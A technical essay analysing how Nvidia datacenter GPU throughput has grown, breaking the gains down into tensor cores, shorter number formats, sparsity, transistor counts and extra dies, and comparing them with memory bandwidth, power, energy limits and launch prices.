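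The MIT approach describes the past better. AI developers moved to tensor cores and 16-bit numbers, and the best Nvidia GPU they could buy for that work in 2025 was thousands of times as fast as the best one in 2007. Epoch's approach is safer for forecasting. Extending a doubling time of 1.43 years assumes that gains as large as the tensor core's will keep arriving about as often as they have since 2007, and nothing in the regression supports that. Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves say they do not assume that number formats can keep getting shorter.

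### Huang's law

Huang's law has had at least three versions. Epoch quotes Huang's original version as a 25-fold improvement every five years, which is a doubling every 1.08 years. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* later claimed a 1,000-fold gain in a decade for a single GPU running trained AI models, or a doubling every 1.0 years. At the Computex trade show in 2024, Huang presented the version in the table, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years.

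The 2024 comparison runs from the P100's 19 trillion operations per second to 20,000 trillion for Blackwell, a ratio of 1,053. IoT World Today reported it as progress beyond what Moore's law predicts, while The Decoder's *Nvidia's Blackwell can train GPT-4 in 10 days* noted that much of it came from lower precision. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers. The Blackwell figure is for 4-bit numbers with structured sparsity, which makes it eight times as high as the dense 16-bit figure:

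20,000 / (2 × 4) = 2,500 trillion FLOP/s

At a fixed 16 bits, throughput therefore grew about 130-fold, doubling every 1.1 years. This is still faster than any rate in the MIT study, because the comparison starts with the last flagship that had no tensor cores. Starting one year later, with the V100, gives 20-fold growth in seven years, or a doubling every 1.6 years.

A newer comparison by Epoch AI adjusts for changes in number format. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 (the Blackwell Ultra in its largest systems) delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which is a doubling every 1.2 years over nine years. The multiple is above 130, probably because the chip is unusually fast in 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its 4-bit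 speed is about three times its 8-bit speed, instead of the usual two.

Huang's figure accurately reflects the largest number on each specification sheet. But it is a poor estimate of the growth rate, because five chips are too few to establish a trend well and the number format cannot shrink from 16 bits to 4 again.

### GPUs and Moore's law

At a fixed number format on ordinary units, GPU throughput has roughly kept pace with Moore's law. Its doubling time is 2.3 years in Epoch's data, which is slightly slower, and 2.0 years for Nvidia's flagships up to 2022, which matches. Growth is faster than Moore's law when tensor cores and shorter formats are included. Doubling every two years would give 512-fold growth from 2007 to 2025, but the best 16-bit figure in the MIT data grew 6,400-fold. That is 12.6 times as much, close to the 13-fold combined increase from the two jumps of 2016 and 2017.

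Even the pooled rate has a precedent. The 16-bit throughput of each year's best GPU grew 69 percent a year, which Del Sozzo and colleagues put slightly below the growth of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. Those processors ran the same programs faster without using shorter number formats.

Nvidia's newest GPUs are slower than earlier ones at 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. The H100 reached 67 trillion FLOP/s in 2022. Three years later, the B300 reached about 1.25 trillion, less than a fiftieth of the H100's rate and about the same as the K20X's in 2012.

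The 40 percent annual growth in the table does not reflect this fall. Del Sozzo and colleagues group GPUs by whether each processor cluster has more than eight 64-bit units. The B300 has fewer, so it belongs to the slower group, and its decline does not affect the faster group's trend. The 40 percent rate is valid for GPUs that kept their 64-bit hardware, which no longer include Nvidia's best GPU for AI. AMD has kept much more of this hardware, and its best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. Yet AMD's peak has also fallen by half, from 163 trillion FLOP/s in 2023 to 79 trillion in 2025.

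## Where the added GPU throughput came from

A GPU's peak throughput is the product of three quantities:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock tick × clock ticks per second

Most of the gains in Nvidia's GPU throughput have come from doing more operations per clock tick. Between the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022, the clock speed for 16-bit work rose only 1.24-fold, and the number of processor clusters (groups of arithmetic units) rose 2.4-fold. The number of 16-bit operations each cluster did per tick rose 16-fold. Together, these changes made the H100 47 times as fast as the P100 at 16-bit work.

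The table below gives the specifications of each generation. Operations per tick are for the whole chip, so multiplying them by the clock speed gives the dense 16-bit peak. Both peaks are in trillions of operations per second and exclude any speedup from sparsity.

| GPU | Year | Transistors (billion) | Die area (mm²) | 16-bit operations per tick | Clock (GHz) | 16-bit peak | Peak in the fastest format |
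|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 610 | 14,336 | 1.48 | 21.2 | 21.2 (16-bit) |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 815 | 81,920 | 1.53 | 125 | 125 (16-bit) |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 826 | 221,184 | 1.41 | 312 | 1,248 (4-bit integers) |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 814 | 540,672 | 1.83 | 990 | 1,980 (8-bit) |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 | about 1,600 | – | – | 2,250 | 9,000 (FP4) |
| B300 | 2025 | 208 | about 1,600 | – | – | 2,250 | 14,000 (FP4) |
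| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | about 1,600 | – | – | – | 35,000 (FP4) |

The P100 and V100 figures are from a white paper by NVIDIA (2017), and the A100's peaks are from slides for a 2022 ACM talk. The table lists the fastest version of the P100, while Huang's comparison used a slower one, rated at 19 trillion. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each of Rubin's two main dies at around 800 square millimetres. Nvidia's presentation at the chip conference Hot Chips (2024) describes Blackwell, the design behind the B200 and B300, as two dies of the largest printable size, so the table gives both GPUs the same area. Some cells are empty partly because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, Nvidia documents its newest GPUs less fully than it used to.

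### What a tensor core does in one tick

A first-generation tensor core takes three matrices of four rows and four columns and calculates

D = A × B + C

Each entry of D is the sum of four products plus the matching entry of C, which takes four multiply-and-add steps. D has 16 entries, so the tensor core does 64 steps, or 128 floating-point operations, per tick. The V100 has 640 tensor cores:

640 × 128 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 trillion FLOP/s

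Programs multiply large matrices by cutting them into small blocks and combining the results. The entries of A and B are 16-bit numbers, but the tensor core can add up their products in 32 bits, which limits rounding errors.

The main saving is in overhead. Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the numbers it needs. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, put the energy cost of this at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction in NVIDIA's 2023 presentation. His figures are for an old 45 nm process, but the proportions are what matter here:

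| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | With overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 |
| Four multiply-and-adds together | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 |
| Tensor-core matrix instruction | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 |

Each operation on a tensor core takes about a fourteenth of the energy because the GPU incurs the overhead once per 128 operations instead of once per two. The arithmetic itself takes no less energy. The tensor core also reads only the 48 numbers in the three matrices, while 64 separate multiply-and-add steps would read 192.

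NVIDIA wrote on its developer site that tensor cores raised throughput "at only modest area and power costs". Its own specifications support this. Each V100 cluster has as many ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit units as a P100 cluster, plus eight tensor cores. Yet the P100 has 273 million transistors per active cluster, and the V100 has 264 million. This comparison is rough because the totals include memory and other circuits outside the clusters, but it suggests that the tensor cores needed relatively few transistors. Both GPUs also have a 300-watt power limit.

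Some of the gain in peak throughput is lost in practice. In theory, the V100's tensor cores are 12 times as fast as the P100 is in 32-bit arithmetic, but they were a little over nine times as fast when NVIDIA timed them multiplying large matrices.

Nvidia later made each tensor core wider. Each one does 256 multiply-add operations per clock cycle in the A100 and 512 in the H100. Although both chips have four tensor cores per cluster instead of eight, the 16-bit throughput of a cluster at a given clock speed doubled in each of those generations.

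Tensor cores speed up only matrix multiplication, so other steps can become the bottleneck. Language models also need exponentials for attention, the step that computes how much each word should influence the others. In *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, NVIDIA gives 4.5 trillion exponentials a second for the H100's generation and 5 trillion for the first Blackwell GPUs. This rate rose 11 percent, while 8-bit matrix throughput rose 2.5-fold. NVIDIA then doubled the rate for exponentials in Blackwell Ultra.

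### Why halving the bits doubles the speed

The wires and registers inside a GPU can move a limited number of bits per clock cycle, so halving the length of each number doubles how many they can move. The P100 used this by processing 16-bit numbers in pairs on its 32-bit units, as AnandTech's *The NVIDIA Titan V Deep Learning Deep Dive* explains. This doubled the rate without adding any units.

Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers shrinks multiplication circuits by more than half. In binary long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the size of the circuit grows with the square of the number of digits. FP32 numbers have 24 significant binary digits and FP16 numbers have 11, so an FP32 multiplier should be (24/11)², or 4.8, times as large. In NVIDIA's presentation, a 32-bit multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and a 16-bit one 1,640,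 a ratio of 4.7.

Halving the number of bits can therefore more than double throughput if designers fill the freed area with more multipliers and can supply them with data. On the B300, going from 8 to 4 bits more than doubles throughput.

This advantage shrinks as the numbers get very short. An FP4 number has only two significant bits, so its multiplier is already tiny. But the sums of the products still need a longer format, so shortening the inputs further doesn't shrink the adder. At 45 nm, a 32-bit floating-point adder takes up 4,184 square micrometres, more than twice the area of a 16-bit multiplier.

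Four bits also allow very few values. FP4 can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. To make the format usable, Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, a scale factor of about 0.005 lets the code for 6 represent it. A further 32-bit factor applies to the whole matrix. The block factors add half a bit per number, so NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number and reduces storage by a factor of 1.8 compared with FP8. According to Nvidia, trained models run in NVFP4 often lose less than about 1 percent in accuracy compared with FP8.

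Developers don't always use the lowest-precision format on a specification sheet. The A100 could multiply 4-bit integers in 2020, but Nvidia left that feature out of the H100's tensor cores. Nvidia added 4-bit floating-point arithmetic with Blackwell.

### How sparsity adds to the peak

Structured sparsity increases peak throughput by skipping multiplications. An AI developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights in a trained model to zero (weights are the numbers a model learns in training). The GPU stores the other two weights and their positions, and fetches only the inputs they multiply. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, so the sparse rating is usually twice the dense one.

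The speed-up is real if the model works as well without those weights. Dally said that some networks can lose half or more of their neurons with no loss of accuracy, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that StatNano (2023) reposted. But a model that can lose half its weights without losing accuracy may still lose accuracy when the zeros must follow this exact pattern.

Sparsity no longer always doubles the peak. On Blackwell Ultra it raises the 4-bit rate by only a third, from 15,000 to 20,000 trillion operations per second. In *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, NVIDIA rates Rubin's 4-bit throughput at 35,000 trillion for training and up to 50,000 trillion for running trained models, and attributes the higher figure to hardware that compresses data as it works. The training figure is the better one to compare with earlier dense peaks.

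### Growth per transistor

From the P100 to the B200, the transistor count rose 13.6-fold and dense 16-bit throughput 106-fold. Throughput per transistor therefore rose 7.8-fold, but unevenly:

| Step | Transistors | Dense 16-bit peak | Peak per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 (2016–2017) | 1.4× | 5.9× | 4.3× |
| V100 to A100 (2017–2020) | 2.6× | 2.5× | 0.97× |
| A100 to H100 (2020–2022) | 1.5× | 3.2× | 2.2× |
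| H100 to B200 (2022–2024) | 2.6× | 2.3× | 0.87× |
| P100 to B200 | 13.6× | 106× | 7.8× |
| V100 to B200 | 9.9× | 18× | 1.8× |

On a logarithmic scale, 71 percent of the gain in throughput per transistor came in 2017, with the step from the P100 to the V100. Manufacturing contributed almost nothing to that step. The V100's die was a third larger, but its 12 nm process packed transistors only 3 percent more densely than the P100's 16 nm process.

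The other large gain came with the H100, whose tensor cores were twice as wide as the A100's and ran at a 30 percent higher clock speed. In the other two steps, throughput grew slightly more slowly than the number of transistors. Designers used some of the A100's extra transistors to enlarge the cache shared by the whole chip from 6 to 40 megabytes, which helps real programs but doesn't change peak throughput.

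Since 2017, 16-bit GPU throughput has kept up with Moore's law only because the B200 has two Blackwell dies. Throughput per die rose ninefold from the V100 to the B200, while doubling every two years would have given 11-fold growth. One Blackwell die is 14 percent faster than an H100 at 16-bit precision.

Without these innovations, throughput would have grown at the rate of ordinary 32-bit units, whose peak rose from 10.6 trillion FLOP/s on the P100 to 80 trillion on Blackwell and 130 trillion on Rubin. That is a 12-fold rise in ten years, while the number of transistors rose 22-fold. Nvidia has been giving a shrinking share of its transistors to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

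### Huang's thousandfold gain

These figures are enough to take apart the 1,053-fold gain in Huang's comparison of the P100 with Blackwell. Each share in the table is that factor's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 4 | 4× | 20% |
| Structured sparsity | 2× | 10% |
| More transistors on each die | 6.8× | 28% |
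| A second die | 2× | 10% |
| Gain per transistor in 2017, mainly from tensor cores | 4.3× | 21% |
| Gain per transistor since 2017 | 1.8× | 9% |
| Choice of chip versions | 1.24× | 3% |

The last row is there because Huang compared a slow version of the P100 with the fastest version of Blackwell. Using the versions in the generation table would reduce his total to about 850. Shorter numbers, sparsity and the 2017 step together account for half the growth on this scale, and extra transistors account for a little over a third.

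### Dally's accounting

Dally's own breakdown gives manufacturing a much smaller role. In 2023 he divided the 1,000-fold gain from the K20X of 2012 to the H100 among four causes. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to Blackwell and a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years:

| Cause | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16× | 32× |
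| Complex instructions, including tensor cores | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Second die | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | about 5,000× |

(The 13 is what remains after dividing 5,000 by the other factors.)

The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, 11 times as many. Dally credits the manufacturing process with only a 2.5-fold gain because he measures its contribution by performance per watt. Since Dennard scaling ended, shrinking transistors by a factor of k has raised density by k² but cut the energy of each switch only by k. Density rose about 7.6-fold between these two GPUs, so k is √7.6, or about 2.8, which is close to his 2.5. The same calculation for Blackwell gives 3.2, compared with his 3. His figures are reasonable estimates of how much more arithmetic each new process allows for the same power.

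Dally's factors are a poor estimate of how much GPUs gained from having more transistors. Peak throughput for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use shorter numbers, tensor cores or sparsity, rose 17-fold, from 3.94 trillion FLOP/s on the K20X to 67 trillion on the H100. Dally's factor of 2.5 for process technology covers only a small part of that. Much of the rest came from larger dies, faster clocks and a power limit that rose from 235 to 700 watts. His list omits these, so his factors for number formats and instructions must include their effects.

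The H100's published speeds give a different breakdown of the same gain:

17 (ordinary units) × 15 (16-bit tensor cores) × 2 (8-bit numbers) × 2 (sparsity) ≈ 1,000

The contribution of number formats also depends on whether energy or speed is measured. Dally counts each halving of the bits as a fourfold gain, because a multiplication then takes about a quarter of the energy. Two halvings, from 32 bits to 8, give his factor of 16. Published speeds usually only double with each halving, which would reduce the factor to 4, and design and additional hardware would have to account for the remaining factor of 4. In the later lecture, he described the step from 8 bits to 4 as "almost" another fourfold gain, but his total of 32 for number formats counts it as only a doubling.

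Dally's method suits a designer who has a fixed amount of power and wants to know which ideas saved the most. The second breakdown is more useful for extending a trend in peak throughput because it includes everything that raised the peak. The claim in StatNano's repost that Moore's law was "a surprisingly small part" of Nvidia's success is true only if the law's contribution is measured by energy.

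### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Shorter number formats help AI developers only if models still work in them. Training a model in a shorter format is harder than running a trained one, because training makes many small adjustments to the weights that coarse rounding can erase.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the best-known evidence for 8-bit training with its V3 model, released at the end of 2024. It did most of the matrix multiplication in training in FP8 but kept attention and several other sensitive parts in longer formats. In tests on smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training. DeepSeek also found that the tensor cores of its H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products, so it had to move the partial sums to ordinary 32-bit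 units at regular intervals.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). They left about a sixth of the main matrix layers in 16 bits. The model scored 62.6 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the same as a model they trained in FP8. Its training loss was about 1 percent higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly over 1.5 percent higher near the end.

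That last detail limits the speed-up. If five-sixths of the matrix work runs four times as fast and the rest runs at the 16-bit rate, the whole becomes

1 / (1/6 + (5/6)/4) ≈ 2.7

times as fast, even before counting steps that aren't matrix multiplication.

The result is good evidence that 4-bit training can work, although it comes from Nvidia, which sells the hardware, and the largest AI models are many times bigger than the one tested. A developer planning a months-long training run has reason to wait for evidence at that scale. Nvidia is designing for 4-bit training anyway, and gives Rubin 3.5 times Blackwell's 4-bit training rate with only 1.6 times as many transistors.

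### Trading away 64-bit arithmetic

Nvidia can also raise AI throughput by taking chip area from other kinds of arithmetic. In the B300, it cut the 64-bit units and, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, replaced them with 4-bit and 6-bit units. This gave the B300 about 50 percent more 4-bit throughput than the B200 from the same number of transistors.

Rubin reverses much of this cut. NVIDIA lists 33 trillion FLOP/s for its ordinary 64-bit units, almost the same as the 34 trillion of the H100's generation. The decline in the B300 was therefore a choice for one product rather than the start of a steady trend. But the throughput of ordinary 64-bit units has not improved in four years, while the transistor count has quadrupled.

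Nvidia also lists 200 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit matrix multiplication on Rubin, up from 67 trillion on the H100. The two figures measure different things, because the H100's tensor cores do 64-bit arithmetic directly, while Rubin emulates it on units built for shorter numbers. Emulation splits each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, which fill seven 8-bit pieces, so multiplying two such numbers in full takes up to 49 short multiplications. Fast low-precision units can make this worthwhile for large matrices. Emulation doesn't help scientific programs that spend most of their time on other calculations, which is why Nvidia still includes ordinary 64-bit units.

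### Which gains can repeat

**Number formats.** Going from 16 bits to 4 gave two halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. A 2-bit number can take only four values, so the next halving would lose far more accuracy than the last. Dally is working on better ways to use the bits. A 4-bit logarithmic format, which spaces its values by equal ratios, has a worst-case rounding error of 9 percent, versus 13 percent for 4-bit floating point. The smaller error could let developers use 4 bits for more of their work, but the numbers would still be 4 bits long.

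**Tensor cores.** Introducing tensor cores in place of single operations gave Nvidia a one-time energy saving of more than nine-tenths. Making them wider has continued to help, but little of the overhead they were meant to reduce is left. Dally says instruction overhead is now about 11 percent, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

Greater sparsity could double peak throughput again if chips kept one weight in every four instead of two. Dally also wants to skip zeros in activations, the intermediate results a model computes. Both depend on models tolerating more zeros, and Blackwell Ultra's smaller gain from sparsity suggests that Nvidia does not always find the hardware worth the chip area.

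Rubin's 4-bit rate per transistor is about twice Blackwell's, so chip designs are still improving, but the improvements increasingly favour 4-bit arithmetic. A developer who trains in 16 bits benefits much less. Nvidia also can't repeat the gains from reallocating chip area to 4-bit arithmetic once that area has been reallocated.

In 2023, Dally expected simpler number formats, sparser models and better memory and communication circuits to sustain Huang's law, according to NVIDIA's account of his talk.

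Without shorter numbers, sparsity, the 2017 step and the second die, GPU throughput would have grown about 12-fold from the P100 to the B200, doubling every 2.2 years. That growth includes the gain from the H100's wider tensor cores. Adding the second die shortens the doubling time to 1.7 years. For extra dies to keep contributing at this rate, Nvidia would need four full-size dies in each GPU by 2032 and eight by 2040.

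## Memory, power and price behind the peak figures

Since 2007 the peak 16-bit throughput of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years. Their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read and write their main memory, has doubled only every 3.41 years. When a GPU can't fetch numbers fast enough, its arithmetic units sit idle, so many programs have sped up much less than peak throughput has. Buyers are also limited by the price of the chips and the electricity needed to run them.

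### The roofline rule

The arithmetic intensity of a program is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Memory that delivers B bytes a second can therefore keep at most B × intensity operations a second going:

delivered FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × intensity)

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson named this the roofline model in 2009, because its graph slopes upwards and then goes flat. The two limits meet where intensity equals peak throughput divided by bandwidth. Below that intensity, faster arithmetic units don't improve performance.

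Del Sozzo and colleagues give the P100's bandwidth as 732 gigabytes a second, and Epoch AI gives 3.3 terabytes a second for the H100. NVIDIA (2026) lists 64 terabytes a second for a server with eight B200s, or 8 for each GPU. The Rubin row uses preliminary specifications from NVIDIA. Speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second:

| GPU | Peak | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte needed to reach peak | Speed at 100 operations per byte | Speed at 1 operation per byte |
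|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21.2 | 0.73 | 29 | 21.2 | 0.73 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 3.3 | 300 | 330 | 3.3 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8 | 281 | 800 | 8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 22 | 182 | 2,200 | 22 |

The H100's peak throughput is 47 times the P100's. A program that does 100 operations per byte of memory traffic runs only 16 times as fast on the H100, and a program that does one operation per byte runs 4.5 times as fast.

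Large matrix multiplications have high intensity. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. If the chip reads each input once and writes the result once, it moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at 16 bits per number, which gives an intensity of n/3 operations per byte. The P100 can reach its peak with matrices of 87 rows, while the H100 needs 900.

Text generation, by contrast, has a low intensity. To produce each token for one user, a language model multiplies its weight matrices by a single column. A matrix of n² weights takes up 2n² bytes and needs 2n² operations, so the intensity is one operation per byte and an H100 runs at 0.3 percent of its peak. Operators raise the intensity by serving many users together, because the chip can then read each weight once and use it for all of them. An H100 would need to serve about 300 users at a time to reach its peak, even before counting the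 separate conversation record that the model has to read for each user.

A B200 in Nvidia's server has 180 gigabytes of memory and takes 22.5 milliseconds to read all of it. If a model fills that memory and uses every weight for every token, one user gets at most 44 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic units are.

Even large matrices reach a high intensity only if the chip can hold enough data close to the arithmetic units. Programs calculate the result in square blocks, keeping the running totals for one block on the chip while they read the inputs from memory. A block with b rows takes 2b² operations for every 2b numbers read, an intensity of b/2 in 16 bits. The P100 therefore needs blocks of 58 rows, with 13 kilobytes of 32-bit totals, and the H100 needs blocks of 600 rows, with 1.4 megabytes. The storage needed grows with the square of the operations per byte. Another tenfold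 rise in operations per byte would take 144 megabytes of SRAM, which has almost stopped getting denser, and that is nearly three times the H100's whole shared cache.

### How fast memory has grown

Estimates of memory growth disagree much less than those of throughput, because memory had no equivalent of the tensor core:

| Doubling time in years | Memory size | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 102 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
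| Del Sozzo and colleagues, each year's best | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Epoch AI, 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 4 (3–6) | 4 (3–5) |
| Epoch AI, general GPUs, 2006–2021 | 3.04 | 3.64 |

Epoch's intervals for the 47 accelerators include the MIT estimates for the full range. Epoch's data stop before the large increases that came with Blackwell.

The biggest change in memory was high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which stacks memory dies and connects them to the processor through a very wide interface. When Nvidia adopted it with the P100, bandwidth more than doubled, from 333 gigabytes a second on the best older card to 732. Capacity was lower at first, at 16 gigabytes compared with 32. Bandwidth among GPUs with HBM has since grown 26.8 percent a year, about twice the rate of cards with ordinary graphics memory.

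According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, peak 16-bit throughput per unit of memory bandwidth rose 32.5 percent a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. They warn that bandwidth could become the bottleneck, a problem often called the memory wall. Much of the increase came with one chip, the V100 of 2017, which introduced tensor cores and had 0.9 terabytes a second of bandwidth. It needed 139 operations per byte to reach peak 16-bit throughput, nearly five times as many as the P100 a year earlier. That requirement had doubled by the time of the H100 and has fallen since.

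For 4-bit work, the number of operations a chip must perform per byte of memory traffic to reach its peak is still rising, from 1,125 on the B200 to about 1,590 on Rubin. Since a 4-bit number takes up half a byte, the fairer comparison is operations per number, which is about 560 on the B200 and 800 on Rubin. Shorter numbers do help programs limited by memory bandwidth, because the same bandwidth carries four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit ones.

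### The share of peak reached in training

Training suits GPUs better than text generation does because training processes many tokens together. Developers usually report the share of the chips' peak throughput that goes to operations the model's mathematics requires. In 2022 Google reported 46 percent for its PaLM model, trained on 6,144 of its own chips. It put OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, trained on V100s, at 21 percent. For the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta reported 43 percent on 8,192 H100s, 41 percent on 16,384, and 38 percent when it trained on much longer texts.

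These runs are within Epoch's old range of 20 to 70 percent of peak throughput, and the share has not fallen steadily as chips have become faster. This supports using peak throughput as a guide to 16-bit training speed, though a few runs on different hardware are weak evidence for a trend.

The move to 8 bits looks less favourable. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, two to calculate the output and four to work out the corrections, so

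6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion / (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion FLOP/s per GPU

That is 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak but only 17 percent of its peak in 8 bits, the format DeepSeek mostly used. Meta got about 400 trillion per GPU from the same generation of chip in 16 bits. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek because its GPUs had slower links, which Nvidia had cut back to meet US export rules, and because V3 sends each token to different parts of the model, which takes a lot of communication. Still, a forecaster who expected training to run twice as fast because the 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak would have been wrong about this run.

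Communication limits training in much the same way as memory does. The H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over Nvidia's own links, so to reach its peak rate it has to do 1,100 16-bit operations for each byte it exchanges. Rubin's 16-bit throughput and link bandwidth are both four times as high, so the ratio is the same. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, each GPU has 900 gigabytes a second of bandwidth in each direction to the other seven in its server, but only 100 to the rest of the cluster through its network ports. Developers therefore divide up a model so that the parts that exchange the most data share a server.

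### Power per chip

Manufacturers specify a thermal design power, the amount of heat the cooling system has to be able to remove. It is lower than the highest power a chip can draw, but it is available for every GPU:

| GPU | Year | Power (W) | 16-bit peak per watt (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | 2007 | 171 | 0.002 |
| P100 | 2016 | 300 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 0.42 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 1.41 |
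| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2.25 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,100–1,200 | 1.9–2.0 |

(Del Sozzo and colleagues inferred 1,100 watts for the B300 from the specifications of a larger system, while SemiAnalysis lists 1,200.)

The power of each year's best GPU rose 8.6 percent a year, doubling every 8.45 years. Across all 102 GPUs, power rose 4.6 percent a year, but release date explains only 16 percent of the variation, so the trend is very weak. Most of the cards use 200 to 300 watts because a standard server slot can't supply more than about 300. Nvidia's top GPUs now exceed that limit, and their power rose by 16 to 20 percent a year from the H100 to the B300.

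The 16-bit throughput per watt of the best GPUs grew 55.4 percent a year, doubling every 1.57 years. Epoch's doubling time for ordinary 32-bit units is 3.0 years, and the tensor core again accounts for most of the difference. The V100 was 5.9 times as efficient as the P100 at the same power. Over the next seven years, efficiency rose 5.4-fold, doubling every 2.9 years. That is close to Epoch's rate and to the rate Koomey and Naffziger found for computing in general after 2000.

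A data centre also has to power processors, networks and cooling. SemiAnalysis puts the total at 1.9 kilowatts for each B300. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs at a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each. By these figures, Rubin delivers about a third more 16-bit throughput per watt than the B300 and about twice as much 4-bit throughput, although the two companies may not count exactly the same equipment.

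Moving data uses much of this power. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations on it. At 5 picojoules per bit, running the memory at full speed would use about 130 of the H100's 700 watts and 320 of the B200's 1,000. Newer memory probably needs less energy per bit, but engineers can't keep raising bandwidth without reducing that energy further.

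### How far chips are from their energy limit

Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient conventional chips could ever become. CMOS, the technology in their title, is the one that nearly all processors use. They added up two costs for each operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

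Physics sets a minimum for the energy per switch. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a result known as Landauer's principle, and a switch that works reliably needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more. The other quantities depend on engineering, so the researchers gave each a range and sampled from the ranges many times:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
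| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of a metre of wire (picofarads) | 20 to 200 |
| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 to 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, or roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

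Part of that room comes from overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800.

The voltage assumption is harder to accept. The middle of the assumed range is about a quarter of a volt, but today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and supply voltages have barely fallen in two decades. If the voltage stayed at 0.6 volts and every other quantity were at the middle of its range, each operation would use 3.6 times as much energy, and the remaining improvement would be closer to 60-fold than 200-fold. The estimate is also optimistic because it counts only short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out main memory access.

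However, Ho and colleagues exclude designs that could exceed the limit. They assume digital chips that keep memory and logic separate and lose the energy stored in a transistor as heat each time it switches. Reversible circuits would recover some of that energy, but nobody has made them practical for processors.

A 207-fold gain over the H100 is 7.7 doublings. Progress would reach that level in about 2034 if each doubling took 1.57 years, or about 2044 at the slower rate since 2017. It would probably slow well before reaching the limit.

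### Launch prices

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that launch prices rose 14.8 percent a year across Nvidia's datacenter GPUs and 22.7 percent a year for each year's best GPU. The best GPU cost $1,300 in 2007 and about $55,000 in 2025. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but inflation accounts for only a small part of the rise.

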